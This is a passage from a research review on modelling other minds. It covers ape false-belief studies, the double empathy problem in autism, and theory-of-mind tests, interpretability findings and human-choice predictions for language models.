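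The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested that simpler effects of the films on attention, which she calls submentalizing, might explain where the apes looked. Krupenye and colleagues replaced the actors with inanimate objects in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (2017), and the apes no longer showed a significant tendency to look at the correct place. This result didn't rule out Povinelli's kind of explanation, since an ape could have a rule that people search where they last faced an object.

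Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, let apes explore a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, some apes found that it was opaque, and others found that they could see through it. The apes then watched a film in which someone moves an object while a person is behind such a barrier. Only the apes that had found it opaque looked to where the person would mistakenly search. Since all the apes saw the same film, a rule about visible behaviour does not easily explain the difference. The apes seem to have used their own experience to work out what the person could see. This is projection, and it succeeds here because ape and human eyes are similar enough that the same barrier blocks both or neither.

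The main reason for caution is that Krupenye's team adapted their looking test from one for human infants that has since proved hard to replicate. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated the original study as closely as they could, with 160 toddlers and help from two of its authors. Only about half the toddlers looked ahead to where the person was about to act, even when this required no thought about the person's beliefs. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* reports similar failures, and some signs that people were looking where the object had last been.

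These failures do not contradict the ape results, but they make it less clear what anticipatory looking measures. On balance, the barrier experiment makes it likely that apes keep track of what others have seen. Researchers still disagree about whether apes also understand beliefs as people do, a question Premack and Woodruff raised more than forty years ago.

### Experience and prediction

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that we might never know what it is like to have a mind very unlike ours, however much else we learned about it. Bats find their way by echolocation, which resembles none of our senses. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in their mouth, but this tells them only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

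Nagel's argument is about experience rather than prediction. Biologists can predict that a hunting bat will call faster and faster as it closes in on an insect, without knowing how the echoes feel to the bat. They learned this from microphones and high-speed film, and their predictions would be just as accurate if bats had no experiences at all. If Nagel is right, there may be facts about human experience that a machine could never grasp, but it could still predict who will take $45 over a gamble.

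### Autistic and non-autistic people

Projection should work much better between two people, who share a species and often a language and culture. It may work less well when only one of them is autistic. In 1985 Baron-Cohen and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 autistic children they tested failed the Sally-Anne test, and many psychologists came to see autism as a deficit in theory of mind. Milton (2012) objected in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* that the difficulty is mutual, because non-autistic people often badly misunderstand autistic people when they try to empathise with them.

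Milton called this the double empathy problem, a breakdown in mutual understanding that grows with the difference between two people's outlooks. He also suggested that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them. Autistic people need to understand the majority to get by, whereas most non-autistic people have little need to understand autistic minds. If he is right, how accurately people model minds unlike their own depends partly on need and practice.

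The failures may occur because people recognise a mental state by comparing a movement with how they would move themselves. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) builds on an experiment by Edey and colleagues in which autistic and non-autistic people moved two triangles to show, for example, one surprising the other. Each group had trouble interpreting the other's animations, and the autistic group made jerkier movements. If so, each group was comparing the other's animations with a way of moving that differed from the one that produced them.

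Schuster and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 49 British and 48 Japanese adults. Non-autistic British participants again did worse with animations made by autistic people, but this pattern did not appear in Japan. Performance also differed for animations of plain actions, which involved no mental states, so the British participants may have had trouble interpreting the movements themselves rather than the mental states behind them.

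In 2020, Crompton, Ropar and colleagues tested communication more directly in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*. A researcher read a surreal story about a bear to one person, who retold it to a second, and so on along a chain of eight. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. Of the story's 30 details, people passed on an average of 12.96 in the autistic chains and 12.40 in the non-autistic chains, but only 8.92 in the mixed chains.

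In Crompton and colleagues' regression, the mixed chains are about five and a half details behind the non-autistic chains at the first retelling, but then lose about 1.6 details per person, fewer than the 2.15 that the non-autistic chains lose. This differs from their conclusion that details disappeared faster in the mixed chains. Much of the gap therefore comes from the first retellings, by three non-autistic people who had heard the story from the researcher. They may have simplified it for an autistic listener, as Crompton and colleagues suggest, or they may have had worse memories. The mixed chains still kept a smaller share of their own first retelling on average, at 52 per cent compared with 59 and 64 per cent in the other two groups.

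Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment with 311 people in chains of six at three universities. They registered their predictions in advance and added a factual passage. This time the mixed chains did about as well as the others. The results for the story were about eight times as likely if the type of chain made no difference as if it did, and the results for the factual passage were 125 times as likely. The only difference found was that the autistic chains, unexpectedly, lost details of the story slightly faster than the non-autistic ones.

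Crompton and colleagues point out that the new participants varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, and that these differences may have hidden the effect of mixing autistic and non-autistic people. They also suggest that younger autistic participants may have worked harder to hide their autistic traits. A simpler explanation is that the original effect was partly luck, given how few mixed chains there were. *All the workplace is a stage*, a 2026 paper, notes the wider criticism that research has not shown that autistic people understand one another better than they understand others. But retelling a story takes little insight into the listener, so even the larger experiment is a weak test of Milton's idea.

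### Expecting a machine to be good at what a person would be

People judge each other's knowledge from small samples. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly add fractions, because people learn fractions first. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences about language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from mathematics to law.

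MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) reports that participants were quite good at predicting from a person's answer to one question whether they would get another right, but much worse at predicting this for language models. For example, people who saw a model solve a problem about consumption and saving became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but Meta's Llama-2 70B solved that problem and got the arithmetic wrong. The same model worked out which position a football player ended up in after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identically worded problem.

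Such mistakes can make a stronger model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who recognises the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and every answer will be right. The same user might reasonably assume that the second model can do all three. If they give it equal numbers of each kind of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

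Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by training BERT, a small language model, to predict people's judgements and comparing its predictions with the answers of eight larger models. The score was higher for confidence when a model was right and for doubt when it was wrong. When both counted equally, people's expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, worst, with 0.466. But when the scoring suited a cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392.

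A likely reason is that a strong model gets most questions right, and each right answer people see makes them more confident that it will answer other questions correctly, including those it will get wrong. However, the reversal at the 99 per cent setting could be chance, since the gap was 0.013, estimated from 500 pairs of questions. The score at that setting mostly reflects how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. It also adjusts for how often each model errs, so it does not show that users of GPT-4 would see more mistakes overall.

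How a model presents its answers can also mislead people. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read a model's explanations overestimated how often its answers were correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

### Models of human play applied to language models

Economists and psychologists have built detailed models of how people play games. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used rock-paper-scissors to test whether these models also describe how language models play. They took the records of 411 people, who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, and had four language models play the same programs under similar conditions. Each program had a pattern that an attentive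 player could exploit.

Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. They scored each program on how well it predicted a player's next move and how simple it was. For each kind of player, they chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. Then they adjusted each program's numerical settings to the other players and tested it on them. The program for people predicted language models less well than the programs made for those models did, and vice versa. But the programs for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 predicted one another's players almost as well as their own.

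The programs differed mainly in how they represented the opponent. The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move, while the Gemini programs count how often each move follows each other move. An opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time, so only counting which move follows which reveals the pattern. The program for people can still learn by trial and error which move works best in each situation, but more slowly. In the actual games, people eventually won about as often as the stronger language models but took longer to reach that level.

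Anyone who expected those language models to play like people would therefore have underestimated how quickly they learn. The same expectation would have overestimated the learning of GPT OSS 120B, a weaker model from OpenAI, which won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues treat their programs as hypotheses about how players decide, not as descriptions of what happens inside the players. They modelled the average person rather than experts, and they studied only one game. Still, their result suggests that researchers cannot simply take a good forward model of human strategy, adjust its settings and use it for a machine.

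### What corrected the errors

The people who misjudged Hans were intelligent and had experience with horses. Pfungst did better because he put Hans in situations where the rival explanations predicted different behaviour. Horowitz did the same when she separated what a dog had done from what its owner believed, and Kano's team did it with the barrier. More years of ordinary contact would not have helped much, because the right and wrong explanations mostly predicted the same behaviour in everyday life.

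Cleverness also mattered, because someone had to think of the rival explanation and a way to test it. Pfungst knew that circus trainers taught horses to respond to small gestures, and he had heard of dogs that seemed to bark out square roots while staring at their master's face. Experiments also produced errors, which other researchers exposed by repeating the experiments with more people or better controls.

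A capable AI that learned only from written records would share some of von Osten's disadvantages. If dog owners have written thousands of posts about guilty looks, reading more of them will mostly make the AI surer of the same mistake. But it will also have read about Horowitz's experiment, and a good reasoner should give that more weight than any number of anecdotes. An AI can learn such corrections from written records only for minds that people have already studied carefully.

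In some ways an AI is better placed than people were. It need not rely on empathic inference, and people, unlike horses, can tell it what they were thinking, though they are not always right. It could also experiment on another AI system more freely than Pfungst could on Hans, for example by asking it the same question a thousand times with one word changed and no memory of earlier trials. However, AI systems change more from year to year than Hans did. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 modelled its opponents at rock-paper-scissors less well than people do, but that result did not predict how well the models they tested themselves would do.

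Vafa and colleagues' results allow a small comparison between general capability and practice at predicting a particular kind of mind. Given one case where a person changed their estimate and one where they did not, BERT correctly told them apart 81 per cent of the time and GPT-4 did so 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. BERT had trained on 18,480 of these judgements and GPT-4 had seen only ten examples, so GPT-4 might have done much better with the same practice. But a version of Llama-2 many times BERT's size, trained on the same judgements, reached only 79 per cent.

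## Theory-of-mind tests given to language models

Since 2023, researchers have given language models many of the theory-of-mind tests that psychologists use on children and adults. Scores rose quickly, and a dispute over what they meant began almost immediately.

### The early dispute

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on stories modelled on the false-belief test. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. The model completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" at a probability of 99 per cent. When the story had Sam open the bag and look, the model gave "popcorn" 100 per cent, so it had kept track of the real contents. Kosinski concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds. He argued that either they had acquired a theory of mind or the tests did not measure one.

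Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the bag to clear plastic. Sam, who has never seen the bag before, can see that it holds popcorn and no chocolate, but she also reads its label, which says "chocolate". She should believe that the bag contains popcorn, but GPT-3.5 gave a 95 per cent probability that she believes it is full of chocolate. The model did better on a sentence about what Sam loves eating and is delighted to have found, giving popcorn 58 per cent and chocolate 36 per cent. Ullman had at first reported a failure on that sentence too, but later traced it to a stray double space in his prompt.

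Other changes led to wrong answers too. The model gave "chocolate" a probability of 98 per cent when Sam could not read, and 87 per cent when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. The model gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket.

Ullman argued that a few such failures should count for more than many successes, because they can show that a system has memorised answers without learning the method. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Kosinski's reply that Ullman had altered only two of the forty tasks. In Kosinski's study, published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

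The failures may also have had less to do with understanding minds than they seemed to. Keller and Eisenmann describe work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of the errors on Ullman's stories came from a poor grasp of the physical world. When Pi and colleagues explicitly stated what a person can see through a transparent bag, many of the errors went away.

Neither Kosinski nor Ullman had tested adults on the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested 757 people on them in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, and the participants failed on half of the alterations. The models also did badly, but the human failures weaken Ullman's assumption that anyone with a theory of mind would find such changes trivial.

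Strachan and colleagues compared 1,907 people with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B on tests of false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas, and stories about things like misdirection. The people and all three models did almost perfectly on false beliefs. GPT-4 beat people on irony, hints and the stories, and did worse than them only on faux pas.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The scored question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. It could make the inference but usually didn't commit to it. They think this may be because its training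 discourages it from making things up.

LLaMA2 beat people on the faux pas test, where the correct answer is always that the speaker didn't know what made the remark offensive. Strachan and colleagues then wrote versions in which the speaker's words implied that they did know, and others that gave no hint. LLaMA2 answered both kinds in much the same way, so its high score probably came from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know.

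Later tests of these older models have had mixed results. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 performed at adult level on nested beliefs, such as what I think you believe she knows, and better than adults when the beliefs were nested six deep. Sclar and colleagues used a program to generate stories in which characters moved about and talked in more varied ways, then searched for the stories that were hard for models. On those, GPT-4o got 9 per cent right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. Because the search selected for failure, these scores show that hard cases exist but are little evidence of how often a model would encounter one.

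### Acting on what others believe

In most of these tests, a model describes what a character believes or predicts what the character will do, and its training text contains many such descriptions. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, devised a game in which the player has to use a judgement about someone's beliefs to choose a move. The model plays A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. All four players start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Players come and go and move objects around, and those outside the room can't see what happens in it. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to tell another player what is in a container or ask another player what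 is in one.

Suppose B sees an apple go into the bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. If B is then asked what is in the bag, B will say "apple" and score nothing, so telling B about the ball is worth giving up half a point. If nobody had moved the apple, or someone had put it back, B would answer correctly anyway, and telling B would waste half a point. A model that always tells its teammate therefore makes the right move only half the time.

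Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, each ten times on 26 kinds of scenario. Ten people also played the game and did well on every part. Ackerman recruited them from chat channels about AI alignment and suspects that they are cleverer and more attentive than most people, so he uses their scores only to show that the rules are clear and the game is playable.

Ackerman reports that when models had to choose a move without writing out any reasoning, those released before mid-2025 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched people at modelling others. His results for seven of the more successful models don't fully fit this pattern. GPT-4o, released in 2024, made the right move 90 per cent of the time when it had to distinguish a teammate who had seen everything from one who had missed a change. The harder task, and the one most like the false-belief test, was to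 tell whether an absent teammate's belief was still true. Only GPT-5.2 did this reliably, getting 98 per cent right. The other six scored between 53 and 63 per cent, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 60.

Yet when Ackerman asked the ordinary question about the same scenarios, what B believed was in the container, six of these seven models averaged 99.7 per cent in cases where B was wrong. (The seventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not keep to one-word answers.) The models could also follow the rules, since the average for all seven on the harder task rose from 64 to 97 per cent when he replaced the story with a list of who knew or believed what. Their typical mistake was to tell B the answer whether or not B needed it. They could work out B's belief when asked, but often did not use it when choosing a move.

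Chain-of-thought reasoning mostly closed this gap. With it, even older models did well at modelling others, and the best were nearly perfect. The models typically listed who had seen what, and their lists were much like the one Ackerman had supplied. Some also worked out that lying to an opponent could be advantageous.

Ackerman then made the scenarios harder by adding either events that changed nobody's knowledge or changes in what somebody knew or believed, for example by moving objects so that B's belief became false and then true again. For the models that could do the task without written reasoning, the extra events made little difference, but the extra changes in knowledge or belief lowered their scores. A model that had only learned a response to the general look of a false-belief story should not show this difference. The result suggests that these models were keeping track of something,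 but it doesn't show that they were tracking beliefs as such, because any running record gets harder to maintain when it needs more updates.

The models did worst at recognising their own ignorance, which people had no particular trouble doing. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, the model's own character leaves the room while the others stay, and the model then learns that it will have to say what is in the box. Somebody may have moved the apple while the character was away, so Ackerman counts asking B as correct. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50 per cent on such questions, which is chance, and no model did notably better. Newer models were no better than older ones.

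The scoring is a problem, though. If B is honest, asking guarantees half a point, because the right answer earns one point and the question loses half. Passing earns a full point if the apple is still there. So a player who thinks it more likely than not that nobody moved the apple should pass, even if they know they can't be sure. Telling a mistaken teammate the truth doesn't involve a guess like this. Two other results still support Ackerman's reading. When he asked the models directly whether they knew for certain what was in the container, they were right only 62 per cent of the time on average. And when he listed what each player knew and reminded the models that things can happen while a player is out of the room, six of the seven got every question right.

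Several recent models reached the human level here too when they reasoned in writing. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, and Ackerman does not claim that models are inherently unable to do this without written reasoning. The "self" in his game is a character who walks in and out of rooms and sees what a person would see, so a model could learn to play that character perfectly without being able to predict what a language model, including itself, will do.

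### Modelling an opponent over many rounds

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 251 people and about 2,100 runs of language models play repeated games. In one game, the player was an employee who chose each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was a program that took into account how its choices would change the employee's expectations. GPT-5, released in August 2025, earned about as much as people did over 150 rounds. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less.

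Sohail and colleagues then told those three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, level with people's. DeepSeek's rose from 18.0 to 25.1 and Gemini's from 14.2 to 22.4. Sohail and colleagues credit better reasoning about the opponent, but the predictions support that explanation only for GPT-4.1, which predicted the employer's choice better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse. These two models may have earned more because they became less predictable themselves, since the groups of players that changed their move more often tended to earn more.

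In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents were programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 adjusted how far ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent, and did better than people. The people believed they were playing another person, so they may have started with the wrong assumptions about their opponent.

### Evidence from inside the models

A network can reach a right answer in more than one way, so researchers have also looked inside the networks. The simplest tool is a probe, a small separate program trained on the numbers a network computes. Researchers run the network on many stories, record those numbers, and train the probe to predict from them whether a character's belief is true or false. If the probe is right about stories it has not seen, the numbers contain information that correlates with whether the belief is true.

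In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu and two colleagues used probes to read beliefs from language models' internal activations. The probes could identify the beliefs of a story's protagonist and those of an all-knowing observer, and the observer's were generally easier to read. More flexible probes did better, but their results are harder to interpret because a flexible probe may be partly inferring the belief itself rather than reading it from the model.

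A probe cannot show that a network uses the information the probe finds. The network may compute something that has no effect on its answer, or the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the belief, such as a mention of someone leaving the room. To find out whether the information matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. Zhu and his colleagues also did this, and the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions changed substantially. Their result showed that the information matters, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer.

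Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that path in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee". Prakash and colleagues also ran the model on a second story, in which Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. They then copied the numbers from the end of the second run into the same place in the first run, one layer of the network at a time.

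When the researchers copied numbers from the late layers, the model answered "tea", as expected if those numbers already contained the answer. When they copied from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions. This is because at that stage the model has only a marker that means something like "the first drink mentioned" and has not yet retrieved the drink itself. In the original story, that drink is beer.

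The model seems to give each character, object and drink a marker for the order in which it appeared. It stores the markers for Bob and his container with the beer, and those for Carla and hers with the coffee. A question about Carla and her container leads it to the marker for the second drink, and from there to the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model creates another marker that lets it add her actions to what Bob believes. When Prakash and colleagues copied in the numbers that carry this marker, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the right drink.

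This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives, because Prakash and colleagues correctly predicted a strange wrong answer. But it comes from very simple stories with two characters, and only from cases where the model had answered correctly. The mechanism they describe is also a general way to track what belongs with what, and would work just as well for tracking which suitcase belongs in which car.

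Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested whether any of this machinery is used only for reasoning about minds. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and the truck's owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. Alice's belief and the photograph both end up out of date. The third version is a few lines of Python, where "b = a.copy()" makes a separate list that keeps its old values when the first list changes, while "b = a" only gives the first list a second name.

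Researchers studied attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one word to another. For each of the 1,920 heads in the model Qwen2.5-14B, they replaced the head's output with its output on a matching text and measured how much the answer shifted. The heads that mattered for outdated beliefs were largely the ones that mattered for outdated photographs and copied lists. The correlation was 0.76 between beliefs and photographs, and 0.87 between beliefs and code.

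Sahin and colleagues then added the signal that the model produces for an outdated photograph to stories about Alice. It shifted the answers about her belief slightly more than the signal from belief stories did. The code signal also shifted them, about three quarters as strongly. The signals transferred less strongly to the other tasks, and the belief signal had only about a third of the code signal's effect on code. So the three signals partly overlap, and Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model also has some machinery only for beliefs. In people, by contrast, one region of the brain responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though researchers dispute how to interpret this.

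A probe that seems to detect a false belief may therefore be detecting any record that no longer matches the world. A model with a general way of handling outdated records can still correctly predict where Alice goes, if all it needs to know about her is that she missed an event. The same method may even work for nonhuman minds if someone tells the model what those minds can perceive and remember.

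### What a pass shows

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two senses of "having" a theory of mind. Most of the favourable studies test whether models give the same answers as people. Most of the unfavourable ones test whether models reach those answers in the way people do, and look for changes to the task that would reveal a different method, so both sides can be right. Sahin's results are consistent with this view, since the model gives the human answer but apparently uses a procedure that is not specific to minds.

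Repeated testing is also difficult because, as Ullman points out, developers can train on a set of test stories as soon as researchers publish it. Hu and colleagues add that companies may use the questions people send to their models to update them, so that a model improves on the published failures while its underlying method stays the same. Ackerman searched about 4.6 trillion words and word fragments of public training data for twelve distinctive phrases from his game and found few or no matches, though he could not search the companies' private data. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend ruling out simpler explanations one at a time and building the case from many experiments, as researchers have done with animals and young children.

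Even a perfect score would not settle whether a system can model unfamiliar minds, because the characters in these stories are people in situations invented by people. Sally lacks one piece of information that the solver has, but she otherwise sees, remembers and searches as any person would. The tests therefore show whether a system can avoid projecting its own knowledge onto others, but show little about whether it can avoid projecting its own way of thinking. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a language model may avoid projecting its knowledge more easily than people do, because it has no viewpoint of its own to set aside.

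Suppose instead that Sally is an AI agent that keeps no memory from one session to the next. She puts the marble in the basket, and her session ends. When a new session begins, she will not look in the basket, because she doesn't know there was a marble. A system that understood people perfectly would wrongly predict that she looks there if it treated her as a person. A capable model would probably get it right if the story explained how her memory works. With a truly unfamiliar mind, nobody can give that explanation, so the observer has to find out what the mind perceives, remembers and wants.

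The scoring also relies on human assumptions. The story about the curtains doesn't state whether Lisa knew they were new. GPT-4 was strictly correct to say so, and lost marks because people would assume she didn't know. That is a fair way to test whether a system understands people, but it would be a poor way to test whether the system can recognise when it lacks evidence about a different kind of mind.

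Mastering folk psychology, the everyday psychology people apply to one another, is still a substantial achievement. People use it all day to guess where a friend will wait or why a colleague has gone quiet, and it works well enough that they seldom notice using it. Despite his doubts about GPT-3.5, Ullman thinks machines that deal with people would do well to understand it. When the minds to be modeled are human, a system that has learned folk psychology from billions of pages already has a serviceable forward model of them.

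That model predicts well where people will look for things, but much less precisely how strongly they want them. Someone could get full marks on all of these tests and still have no idea how many people would choose $45 over a 50% chance of $100.

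## Predicting what people choose and say

Researchers can test a forward model of people directly by asking a system to predict choices people have already made and answers they have already given. Larger language models do better on most kinds of question, but not on gambles such as a choice between a sure $45 and an even chance of $100.

### Gambles

Liu and colleagues asked five language models from 2024 which option a person would choose in each of 9,831 gambling problems from their collection. At least 15 people had answered each problem.

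Suppose someone can choose between $3 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4. The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × $4 = $3.20, so someone who maximises expected value takes it. Prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people actually choose, predicts that the person will keep the $3. With the settings that fitted their median student, an 80 per cent chance counts as about 61 per cent and each extra dollar adds a little less value than the one before, so the gamble is worth about as much as $2.27 for certain.

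When GPT-4o wrote out a chain of thought, it predicted that people would choose almost exactly as expected value recommends. Its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the expected-value rule, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with the rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at about 0.61 with those choices.

Despite these figures, GPT-4o can't have predicted people's choices much better than the rule did, because its predictions differed from the rule's on only about 3 per cent of the problems. The 0.48 probably comes from comparing the rule with the majority's choice on each problem, and the 0.61 from a comparison with the exact share of people who chose each option. If so, the rule picked the more popular option about 74 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o did about as well.

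More capable models predicted more rational choices. The correlation between their predictions and expected value was 0.57 for Llama-3-8B, 0.80 for Llama-3-70B and 0.94 for GPT-4o. The correlation with people's actual choices was 0.46 for Llama-3-8B, 0.62 for Llama-3-70B and 0.61 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o was no better than the larger Llama at predicting people, even though its predictions followed expected value more closely.

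GPT-4o also seems to have been projecting. When Liu and colleagues asked it to make the choices itself, its answers correlated with expected value at 0.92, close to the figure for its predictions about others. They also changed the actor, as in Premack and Woodruff's check. When they described the person as a man or a woman in one of three age groups, the correlation with expected value stayed between 0.96 and 0.97. When they replaced the person with a monkey, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, and the correlation fell to 0.87. The predictions for monkeys also fitted the real human choices better than the predictions for people did, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.53 to 0.55.

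Without a chain of thought, the models' predictions were less rational but no more accurate. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's answers. In the best-fitting theory, the model predicts that people weigh probabilities correctly in most cases and ignore them completely in the rest. Someone who ignored the probabilities in the example above would treat $4 and nothing as equally likely, value the gamble at $2 and take the $3. Many people would make the same choice, but someone who ignored probabilities would also take the $3 over a 99 per cent chance of $4.

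The wording of the question may have encouraged these results, because it described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to use expected value. Liu and colleagues also had no human predictors to compare with the models. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people also predicted that others would be closer to indifferent about risk than they were.

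The models' inverse inferences, from choices to preferences, were much closer to people's. In an experiment by Jern and colleagues, people saw 47 choices that someone had made between bags of candy, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for one colour. For example, someone who takes a bag with a single black candy over a bag with four other colours probably likes black a lot, but taking the only bag available reveals nothing. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. When electric shocks replaced the candies, the correlation was 0.87.

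People's rankings of the candy choices nearly matched those of an ideal observer who assumes that others are noisy-rational. So people expect one another to be more rational than they are, and the language models had learned this mistake along with the rest of folk psychology. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why a model's choices can seem human to people. The mistake is also a problem for any AI system that has to infer people's values from their choices.

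### Twenty kinds of question

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models could predict what share of people gave each answer to questions from 20 datasets. These included opinion polls, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and the same gambling problems.

The SimBench score measures how much closer a prediction is to the real shares than an even split would be. Suppose 70 per cent of people take the $3. An even split is off by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 60 per cent is off by 10, which halves the error and earns 50 points out of 100. A model that predicts that everyone takes the $3 is off by 30 and scores minus 50, even though it has correctly identified the more popular answer. (The real calculation compares each error with the average for the whole dataset.)

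Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.8. Most of the models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, meaning that predicting an even split would have been more accurate. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, and the differences between the models are more informative.

Within a family of models, larger ones scored higher, and each doubling of the number of parameters added roughly the same amount to the score. Extra reasoning made almost no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it could reason at length before answering, and the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 with little reasoning to 29.0 with a lot. Hu and colleagues suspect that written reasoning leads to overly rational predictions, which fits what GPT-4o did with the gambles.

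This is probably not true of all reasoning. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes how Zhu and colleagues rewarded a model for correctly predicting people's risky choices. The model's chains of thought then contributed to its accuracy. Reasoning may help if a model has been trained to reason about what people will do, and not only about what they should do.

The kind of capability also mattered. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with scores on a test of advanced mathematics. Eight models is a small sample, but the difference is what one would expect if knowledge of the world helps in predicting people much more than mathematical skill does.

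The models were best at predicting what people say about themselves and their opinions. They were worse at predicting choices, whether between gambles or in moral dilemmas. They did worst on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy theories, and on ratings of jokes, where even the best models often did worse than simply predicting that answers would be evenly split. Developers train assistants to avoid manipulation and conspiracy theories, which may make it harder for the models to predict the answers of people who are manipulative or believe such theories.

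### What more computing power would bring

Comparing models from different companies can't separate the effect of size from the effects of data and design. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, therefore used 85 base models with the same basic design, trained on the same collection of web text. The models differ in size and in the computing power used to train them, over a hundredfold range.

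They fitted scaling laws of the form log L ≈ α + β log C, where L is the model's error and C is the computing power. If β is −0.1, for example, ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. Computing power alone explained 97 per cent of the variation in error on psychological experiments, 85 per cent on opinion surveys, and 88 per cent on forecasts of how people's answers change over the years. This is good evidence that training bigger networks to predict more text gives them a better forward model of people, as the argument from text prediction implies.

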